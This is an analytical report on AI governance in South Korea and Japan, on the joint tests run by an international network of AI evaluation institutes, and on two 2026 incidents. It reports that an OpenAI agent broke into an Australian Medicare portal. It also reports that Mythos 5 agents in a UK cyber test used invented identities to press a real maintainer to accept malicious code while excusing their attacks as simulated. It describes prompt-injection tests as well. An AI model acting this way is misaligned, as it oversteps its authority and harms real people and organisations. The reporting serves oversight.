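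The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so they could begin on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. According to AlgeriaTech, the duties already apply, and the ministry can still investigate and issue orders in the meantime.

A suspension order could hurt South Korea as well as the developer, and a government that worries about losing foreign models will hesitate to suspend one itself. In August 2026 the council's new standing vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, warned that export controls on the best frontier models could return at any time, citing the US restriction on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. He wanted South Korea to keep building its own AI for this reason (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

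### Reporting an incident within 24 hours

The draft rule of August 2026 would also set deadlines for reporting safety incidents that involve the largest models. A company would have to notify the ministry within 24 hours of learning of an incident. Within seven days of that notice it would have to describe its first response, and within 15 days explain the cause, the damage, and how it would remove any remaining risk and prevent a repeat.

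If a qualifying Corvane model shut down a Busan hospital's booking system and Corvane learned of it at noon on 1 March, it would have to notify the ministry by noon on 2 March. If it waited until then, the full explanation would be due on 17 March.

BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wants a longer first deadline and points out that the EU allows up to 15 days for high-risk systems. This comparison is somewhat selective, because the EU's code for models sets a two-day limit for critical infrastructure and India's CERT-In has a six-hour rule. A first notice can be short, and the ministry needs it to warn other hospitals.

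BSA has a better case against the 15-day limit. Finding out why a large model behaved as it did can take months, and a company that must name a cause by a fixed date may name the most convenient one. The EU code's limit of 60 days after the incident is resolved seems wiser.

The association also objects that the draft defines risk partly by fundamental rights, which in the Korean constitution include privacy, property and the choice of occupation. Companies might report every wrong answer that touched on one of these rights, or assess fewer risks so they have less to report. A list of specific harms would reduce both problems. BSA suggests listing death, serious injury and major property damage. That list would leave out a system that unfairly refused thousands of people a job, so the ministry should probably add large-scale discrimination.

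### Who is responsible for a modified model

Under the draft, a company that modifies a model substantially, and so brings it under the duty, would take on all the obligations. Suppose a firm in Busan trains Corvane-5 further on medical records, using another 1.5 × 10²⁵ calculations and raising the total from 9 × 10²⁵ to 1.05 × 10²⁶. The Busan firm would have done only a seventh of the calculations, but it would have to assess risks from the model's whole life, including training data it has never seen. Corvane would have no obligations, because its own version is below the threshold.

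BSA is right that this would be unfair, but the case should be rare. At the speed assumed earlier, 1.5 × 10²⁵ calculations would take more than 10 million chip-hours, or about $20 million at $2 an hour. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. The problem would become common only if developers stopped training just below the threshold, so that a little fine-tuning pushed their customers over it. The ministry could prevent this by making the original developer share responsibility, or at least hand over its documents. BSA instead proposes limiting customers' duties to the risks they create, which would leave nobody responsible for the other risks.

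### What a statute adds

| | Japan | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination body | AI Strategic Headquarters | Presidential Council on National AI Strategy |
| Chair | Prime Minister | President |
| Expert committees in the Act | None | Yes |
| Technical institute in the Act | No | Yes |
| Main duty of developers | Cooperate with government measures | Manage and report risks, for the largest models |
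| Highest fine | None | 30 million won |

A statute makes a coordination body harder to abolish. Yoon's committee lasted about a year because his successor's government needed only a new regulation to replace it. A future president would need the National Assembly to remove the present council, and a Japanese prime minister would need the Diet, Japan's parliament, to remove the headquarters. Their form is easier to change. The Assembly renamed the Korean council and changed its membership before the Act took effect, and a presidential decree settles many details of how it works. On 21 January 2026 that decree also repealed the earlier regulation on the committee, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*.

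The laws add less to the bodies' authority than to the government's duties. The Japanese headquarters can overrule a ministry because the Prime Minister leads it, and the Prime Minister could do so without the Act. The government must now have a plan, get the cabinet's approval for it and publish it. India's group has no such duty to publish.

Neither law lets the coordination body investigate a company. Japan leaves investigations to ministries and regulators under other laws. In South Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT drafts the detailed rules, investigates companies and issues fines, but it also promotes the industry. Amendments due to take effect in July 2026 extend its promotional role. For example, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (Shin & Kim, 2026) describes a scheme to identify AI products that public bodies should consider first when buying. The ministry's two roles will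 conflict if it has to suspend a product that it has recommended to schools.

The Korean Act also leaves the compute threshold to the decree, which has the advantage that the government could lower it to 10²⁵ without asking the Assembly. Corvane-5 would then meet the compute condition. Some Korean developers' models might also meet it, but harmless ones could still be exempt because they would not meet the third condition, a risk of broad and serious harm.

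### Too weak or too burdensome

Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that South Korean officials presented the Act as the first in the world to impose legal safety duties on frontier AI. South Korea may be the first single country to impose such duties, but the EU's duties for developers of these models had applied since August 2025.

South Korean critics disagreed about whether the rules did too much or too little. The Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"* reported that 65 experts formed a group in March 2025 to study amendments to the Act's scope, duties and sanctions. It also reported companies' complaints that a law meant to promote AI had become a regulatory one. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, criticised the Act's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory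 triggers". It argued that the Act should cover only systems that create new problems for governance.

Others thought the draft decree would leave AI "effectively unregulated". *S. Korea* (Lee, 2025) described a backlash over its limited scope, its neglect of risks to human rights and the delay in penalties.

The ministry tried to answer both sides. In September 2025 it promised the "minimum necessary regulation" and a period of guidance before any fines, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. Yoo's (2025) *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reported that in December the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves but promised to enforce them flexibly. In March 2026 it set up a group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations to consider further changes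 to the Act. BSA, a member of the group, expects it to examine whether compute is still a suitable trigger, and has asked the ministry to postpone the new safety rule until the group has finished.

Critics who call the Act too weak have the stronger case on the largest models. The duty does not cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and the fine is worth a few minutes of a large developer's turnover, so it can hardly be an unbearable burden on the industry. The complaint about vague definitions is fair, but the ministry can clarify them without suspending the duty. Postponing the rule would also leave companies without clear deadlines for reporting an incident while the group deliberates.

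The ministry has also continued to use voluntary measures. In August 2026 the government announced national ethics principles with three core values and seven guidelines. Experts quoted in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) said these were closer to a declaration of values than to enforceable rules. The government replied that it would add guidance based on real cases, and checklists that each sector could use to assess itself.

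In Japan, the complaint that the law is too weak has more substance than the complaint that it is too burdensome. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* describes the obligations on private companies as limited. The government can analyse an incident only as far as the company involved is willing to explain it, and companies have less reason to explain when they have more to hide.

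## The international network of institutes and its joint tests

The Japanese and South Korean institutes belong to an international network that has published three joint tests of AI models since 2024. The network has no legal powers and has used these exercises mainly to learn how to test. Institutes sometimes got quite different scores for the same model, and a few members ran most of the tests.

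### Members, outsiders and a new name

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India is not among them, although the network planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. The network has tested models in Telugu and Hindi without an Indian institution to check the results.

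China is also outside the network. Around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' institutes. It is a coalition of existing organisations, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a new government laboratory. It gives foreign institutes a Chinese partner to talk to, but it had no documented part in the joint tests.

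The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In early December 2025, CAISI, the US centre, hosted members in San Diego, where they confirmed the change of name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from their own institutes' names earlier that year, which probably made the new name easier for them to support. Britain also became the network's coordinator.

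### The pilot: one model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the exercise used three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems, reading comprehension questions, some of them unanswerable, and a test in fourteen languages that only the American institute ran. The first two were probably too easy to reveal much about a leading model, but the institutes wanted to compare their methods.

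| Institute | Mathematics, first result | Mathematics, corrected | Reading comprehension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | No change | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | No change | 82.7 |

The low first result in mathematics came from the test setup. After sharing their code and logs, the three teams found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers differently. A correct solution can score zero if the software cuts it off early or extracts the wrong number from it.

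The reading scores, which run from 0 to 100, differed for another reason. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. None of the three scores is wrong, but the American score is closer to what the model can do when somebody makes an effort. That matters more for a dangerous ability, because an attacker will also make an effort.

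Differences of this size could affect policy. Suppose several governments agreed to restrict any model that scored above 80 on a test of cyberattack ability, and their institutes tested Corvane-5, the hypothetical model from the earlier sections. If their scores differed as much as they did on reading comprehension, the United States would restrict the model while the United Kingdom and Singapore allowed it.

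In the language test, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The American team had given it worked examples only in English, so the prompts may explain part of the gap.

### The second exercise: ten languages

Singapore's institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, had a leading role in all three exercises. It led the second with Japan and Britain, according to Singapore AISI's February 2025 summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the multilingual part.

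The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source testing platform, and wrote the instructions for marking the replies. Staff from the network's members then judged whether each reply was acceptable, as did a third AI model.

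On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points. Some gaps were larger than the averages suggest. In Japan's analysis, attacks that planted hostile instructions in a prompt succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

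The AI judge was unreliable in some languages. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese replies and 15.0% of Telugu ones. These rates understate its unreliability, because most replies were acceptable and therefore easy to mark correctly. In one set of 400 Japanese replies, people found 81 unacceptable, and the judge caught only 41 of them.

People's judgements also depended on where they lived. Canada's team wrote its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but assessed the replies under Canadian law. One prompt, which involved copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, no longer tested a breach of copyright because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016.

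The British institute led and ran a separate set of cybersecurity tests. France contributed one of its own benchmarks, and Japan and South Korea translated others.

### The third exercise: AI agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. All the members except the United States took part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

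Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, while Cantonese and Malay dropped out. The tools were simulations, so an agent that agreed to transfer stolen money moved nothing. There were three types of task:

- The user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. To pass, the agent had to refuse.
- The user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hostile instruction, for example to send private data to a stranger. The agent had to avoid following it.
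- The request was harmless but vague or risky, such as posting a file of tweets, one of which contained a password. The agent had to ask for clarification or leave the password out.

One model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. With 156 tasks, a score for one model in one language has a margin of error of roughly seven or eight points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

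The pass rate also does not distinguish unsafe agents from incompetent ones. An agent could fail a harmless task because it could not operate its tools, and execution failures affected about 30% of harmless tasks in English. In Farsi, however, incompetence could make an agent look safer. Canada's team found that both models resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at carrying them out. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

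AI judges again did poorly. They disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and disagreed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case, the judges classed a request to transfer money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

For the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two other models on 119 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. For one benchmark, they used an implementation written by the US centre, although the United States did not take part. Australia drew on researchers from five outside organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, so a member can take part without employing every specialist itself.

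The choice of benchmark affected the success rate far more than any setting the institutes changed. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference, and raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. More randomness in the replies worsened one model's results but not the other's. The detailed results and the list of key findings differ on which model this was, and the detailed results are probably right because they include the figures.

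Flaws in the tests may have caused some of the failures. Keyword searches found signs of technical problems, such as missing files, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one exercise, the instructions named the wrong file and caused four of the ten attempts to fail. An institute that looked only at the final scores would have counted those failures as evidence that the model was harmless.

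### Guidance in 2026

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the network published in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty, and check transcripts for faults. Each of these points would have prevented or exposed a problem in the joint tests. Members had not agreed on how much information to share or how to test whole AI systems rather than just models.

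Members met again in Seoul in July and completed their first guide for outside evaluators. It covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings and scoring needed for comparable results, ways to draw out a model's full ability, and debugging. Three institutes also published their own advice. Singapore's wrote about realistic tests of whole systems, and Canada's argued for openness except about details that would help an attacker. France's advised evaluators with little money to start with quick tests and to ask which decision the results could change.

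Adan and colleagues found no fourth published joint test by October 2026. The guide should help, but without another test nobody can tell whether institutes that follow it now give the same model the same score.

### Who designs a test and who runs it

Having one institute run everything, as Singapore did for the languages, avoids many of the differences that caused problems in the pilot, but it makes the other members dependent on that institute. Adan and colleagues examine this problem with a framework called PAAI, which stands for power, access, adequacy and independence.

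They divide power in two. An evaluator has design authority if it decides what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. It has infrastructure authority if it controls the resources the test runs on, such as computers and access to models. Combining the two gives four configurations:

| | Evaluator controls the infrastructure | Others control the infrastructure |
| --- | --- | --- |
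| Evaluator designs the test | Constrained independence: Uganda's Sunbird AI ran its own speech-recognition study on grant-funded chips | Dependent innovation: the African research community Masakhane built a benchmark for 64 languages but relied on cloud credits |
| Others design the test | Execution without design: the EU's AI Office ran cybersecurity tests in the third exercise | Extractive collaboration: Kenya's institute supplied tasks and language skills |

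The boundaries involve some judgement. For example, the framework treats a charity's grant as under the evaluator's control but a company's computing credits as only partly so, because the company could withdraw them. Grants also run out, so Sunbird may be less secure than its category suggests.

Adan and colleagues then coded each member's role in each exercise. Ten members were in the network for all three exercises, but the United States missed the third, so there are 29 records.

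| Member | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it led or designed new parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

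In all three exercises, the leading institutes also ran models. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented run in any of the exercises. Canada is a rich country, so poverty alone cannot explain the pattern.

Seven of the 29 records show no specific role, because the pilot's report named only the three leaders. The reports on the other two exercises may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. They also leave unclear whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models but could not, or agreed to do other work. The Australian Department of Industry names Japan as a joint leader of the third exercise, whereas the coding gives Japan only a contributing role.

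"Extractive" also seems too strong a word for the joint tests. Canada had neither kind of authority, so its part would count as extractive too, but it is hard to see how Singapore exploited Canada. The label better fits another of the paper's cases, in which hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a Spanish study of fetal ultrasound and the Spanish team did all the analysis. That study needed only one consumer graphics card, so a lack of hardware did not keep the hospitals out of the analysis.

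### Kenya's part in the tests

Kenya's institute did more in each successive exercise. In the second, its staff marked the Kiswahili replies and wrote the analysis. They found a model that refused to reveal a secret word and then revealed it, and an AI judge that failed to recognise a refusal beginning with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). In the third, the institute wrote ten new tasks, with their simulated tools, on fraud such as phishing and impersonation, some of which mentioned the mobile money service M-Pesa. The institute also translated the tasks into Kiswahili, marked the results and helped to analyse the cybersecurity tests.

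In the Kiswahili tests, one model passed 51% of the tasks and the other passed 20%. The weaker model refused none of the 29 openly harmful requests to leak sensitive information. This work was useful because a bank in Nairobi, for example, could learn more from that result than from a high score in English.

Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, and the scoring followed Singapore's framework. There is no record that Kenya's institute ran a model itself.

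Suppose Corvane updates an agent that many Kenyans use to send money, and the institute wants to know whether the new version will help someone impersonate a phone company. The institute already has suitable tasks and people who can judge the replies. It would also need access to the updated model, the simulated tools and staff who can operate the software. The software, Moonshot, is open source, so the institute could get it without asking anyone.

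Computing costs would probably not be the main obstacle to a small test. If each of the 156 tasks used 50,000 tokens, a run would take 7.8 million tokens and cost about $39 at $5 per million. The cybersecurity tests could cost far more. Ten attempts at each of 119 exercises, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, could use almost 3 billion tokens, which would cost about $3,000 for one model even at $1 per million. The institute would have to pay again for each new setting it tried.

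Experience is harder to acquire. If Kenya's institute scored the updated agent ten points lower than Singapore's had scored the old one, it would have to work out whether the agent had become worse or its own setup had a fault. In the pilot, three teams needed each other's code and logs to answer that kind of question. People who have only marked finished transcripts get little practice at explaining such differences.

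According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing resources of its own. They want every participant in a joint test to have direct access to the models, with written terms on how long that access lasts. They also want each participant to lead at least one part of the test, including its scoring.

If every member wrote its own scoring rules, the results would again be hard to compare. It would be simpler for each member to repeat the common test in its own language. Australia and Japan did this for Mandarin and Japanese in the second exercise, to see whether running the models on a different system changed the results. If Kenya did the same for Kiswahili, it would gain the experience it lacks, and the network would learn whether Singapore's results can be reproduced elsewhere.

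### What a readiness checklist can measure

International ratings try to compare capacity across many more countries than the network has members. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assesses 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of its three leads, also chairs the EU's Scientific Panel. Contributors included staff of AI developers such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax.

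The assessment has six dimensions and 22 indicators, and uses public information up to 31 August 2026. It measures whether a country has publicly verifiable arrangements in areas such as law, institutions, standards, evaluation, compliance, incident reporting, training and international cooperation. It excludes military AI and, according to the report, should not be treated as a ranking.

Most of the countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. At most seven of the 24 (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The same was true of controls on what AI systems may do once in use.

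This pattern is believable because a government can found an institute much faster than it can build the skills to test a frontier model. Qiao and colleagues score institutions and evaluation separately, so they don't treat a body's existence as proof that it can do its job.

Public arrangements are still an indirect measure of an institute's ability. An institute could publish a testing programme, join every international exercise and still depend on somebody else to run the models. An assessor who relied on public information could easily overrate India's institute, because a list of research projects doesn't prove that it can test a model. The assessor could also underrate the US centre, which has tested many models but stopped publishing its reports.

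A practical test would be more informative. The network could give all the institutes the same open model and a small set of tasks, ask each institute to run the tasks without help, and publish the scores with the settings and transcripts. The pilot took three institutes no more than two months, including the time they spent finding their mistakes.

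## Two incidents of 2026 and how governments responded

Australia and Britain each had a serious incident involving AI agents in mid-2026. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal, and the government learned of it only when OpenAI emailed in September. In July agents in a test at Britain's AI Security Institute acted against real people and organisations. The institute noticed within days and published a report a week later. Neither incident seems to have done much direct harm. But Australia depended on OpenAI to tell it what had happened, and the British institute has been the main investigator of its own test.

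### Three months from the breach to the Prime Minister's office

Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, runs an online portal for Medicare statistics. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from another health agency, it broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That account draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the minister for government services tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

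| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public | Still only OpenAI, because nobody reads the email that day |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Security staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox | Services Australia's security team |
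| 14 September | The team starts to check the reported flaw | The agency's technology executives |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw | The same people |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the centre of government | The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| By 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese describes the breach in a speech at the United Nations | The public |
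| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations and announces a regulator | The public |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reported that Albanese dated the breach to 18 June. He probably gave that date because it was still 18 June in the United States.

The Prime Minister's office learned of the portal breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia, and the government took the last nine. A legal deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident, like those in the EU's code and South Korea's draft rule, could have removed most of the 29-day delay, but it would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner. For that, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents as they worked.

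OpenAI's delay in finding the breach is easier to excuse than its delay in warning others. It found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. It may have needed some time to check what it had found, but a first warning should not have taken a month.

Australia was responsible for the remaining delay. The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but it sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for the public. After the security team confirmed the flaw, about four days passed before the national cyber officials heard about it. The messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

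OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, personal information or login details, deleted anything, or kept its access. Albanese later called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

### Who investigated the breach

Services Australia checked the flaw and worked on repairs. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been affected, and that Albanese had complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. At the end of September the government ordered departments to review the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

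Albanese also commissioned a wider review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) ran it with Services Australia, Australia's AI Safety Institute and three other bodies, including the signals intelligence agency, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). At first the government released only the recommendations, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. PM&C has since published a report, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, with sections on reporting duties, criminal law, information sharing between agencies and the government's cyber defences.

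Services Australia therefore helped to review an incident in which the warning had been delayed in its own inbox. Its staff had to take part because they knew what had happened, but they could have done so as witnesses. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the report made clear that Australia's cyber agencies were among the best in the world, but some of those agencies had helped to write it.

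The review mainly concerned the government's arrangements. Most of what is known about what the agent did, and why, comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research were given access to OpenAI that summer to study the Hugging Face hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, two weeks after OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach and two weeks before OpenAI told Australia. But the investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, so it did not include the Medicare breach, which had happened a week before that.

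### A regulator and a new offence

On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke mandatory safety duties, refused independent checks of their models, or failed to "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents.

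None of this was law yet. The relevant recommendation only asks the government to "consider" compulsory reporting, though The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presented it as settled. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. In its announcement, the government went further than the text it accepted, and the legislation is due in 2027. The recommendation mentions "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents, so a rule on those lines could cover an agent that ignored its instructions without breaking into anything.

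The review also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". Hacking laws usually apply only when a person intended to break in, and OpenAI has said the breach was unintentional. Several Australian AI experts wanted the company prosecuted anyway. When journalists asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

Suppose Corvane, the hypothetical developer from the earlier sections, gave an agent open internet access with nobody watching, and the agent broke into a hospital's records. Under the proposed offence, prosecutors would have to show that Corvane had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, but not that anyone at the company had wanted the records. It would be difficult to decide which steps are reasonable when industry practice changes every few months.

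### Australia's AI Safety Institute

Australia's institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, part of the national AI plan, gives it the job of monitoring and testing AI and sharing information about new capabilities, risks and harms. It advises and supports ministers, agencies and regulators, who keep responsibility for harms in their own fields, and it has no enforcement role.

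In March, Bello y Villarino and Fraser complained in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (2026) that the plan for safety was little more than "a single dot point". The government had also dropped its own proposal for an advisory body of AI experts. FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026) reports that in July Albanese promised an AI office in his department to replace what he considered a case-by-case approach, and that the opposition objected that it would only add bureaucracy. Australia has acquired a coordination body and a technical institute but given up its planned expert committee.

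In the Medicare case, the institute heard of the breach at about the same time as the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI was right to contact Services Australia, which had to repair the portal. But the agency's security staff could not be expected to explain why an agent with a research task had broken into a server, or whether the same model might do it again. Answering those questions is the institute's job, and it lost more than a week before it could start.

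The November plan would give the institute a larger role. The institute would carry out independent safety assessments of models, and the new regulator would penalise companies that refused them. Britain's institute has no such regulator to enforce its assessments.

The plan will also require many more skilled testers. Australia borrowed researchers from outside organisations for the 2025 joint test of agents. That is practical when the timetable is flexible, but harder when a developer wants to release a model next week. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the people who would test models and investigate incidents: "Where are those people in the plan?" The government should answer that question before it sets the regulator's start date.

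### The British test of July 2026

In late July the British institute was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network on which AI agents practise attacks, with an older one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in the network.

The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, stresses that the internet access was deliberate, so the agents did not escape from their isolated environment.

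Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 actions against people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent offered malicious code to a real open-source software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

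Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21% is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so a single bad run could lead to several more.

The institute's security team discovered the incident on 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The institute stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody had built monitoring to watch this test while it ran.

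According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) the same day. Before publishing, the institute also told GitHub, which hosted the software project, worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted others who were affected. The public learned of the incident a week after its discovery, whereas OpenAI took at least four weeks to send Services Australia a private email.

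### Faults in the test and faults in the model

In its report, the institute is fairly candid about its mistakes. In some runs it had set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. It had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet. It had also accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

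These mistakes don't explain everything, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The institute also describes the test conditions as unlike those of released products, which is true of products for the general public. But Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations without the safety filters built into its public model, Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, so the test was closer to some real uses than the institute's caveat suggests.

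The institute described open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in frontier evaluations. Under Australia's proposed offence, a company on trial for a similar incident could cite this to argue that a government laboratory had considered the same settings reasonable. That argument would have been much stronger in June, before the institute published its lessons.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour. By 1 October it was able to resume most testing, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced. It had made three changes, with support from the NCSC:

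- Staff must justify internet access for each test, and network controls limit what an agent can reach.
- Monitoring follows a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Designers assume that a capable model may exceed its task, and they check that the task has a legitimate solution.

The last change would help even if a future model were better behaved, because an impossible task also gives a misleading measure of ability.

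On 23 October the institute and Anthropic each published an investigation of the model's behaviour. The institute's investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar behaviour to a lesser degree.

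In some replays, the institute's researchers told the model that the target was a real and uninvolved person, and the attack rate did not fall (AISI 2026). This partly answers the objection that the people in the replays really were simulated, so the model had reached the right conclusion there, if for bad reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that it thinks it is in a simulation. This is good advice, since a model could otherwise excuse almost anything by claiming that nobody was real.

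Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but also remarked more often that they were being tested. Anthropic may have improved the models' conduct, or the models may have become better at recognising tests, and these results cannot fully distinguish between the two explanations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines in depth the most serious of the nine transcripts in which Mythos 5 broke the limits, then turns to the other eight. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

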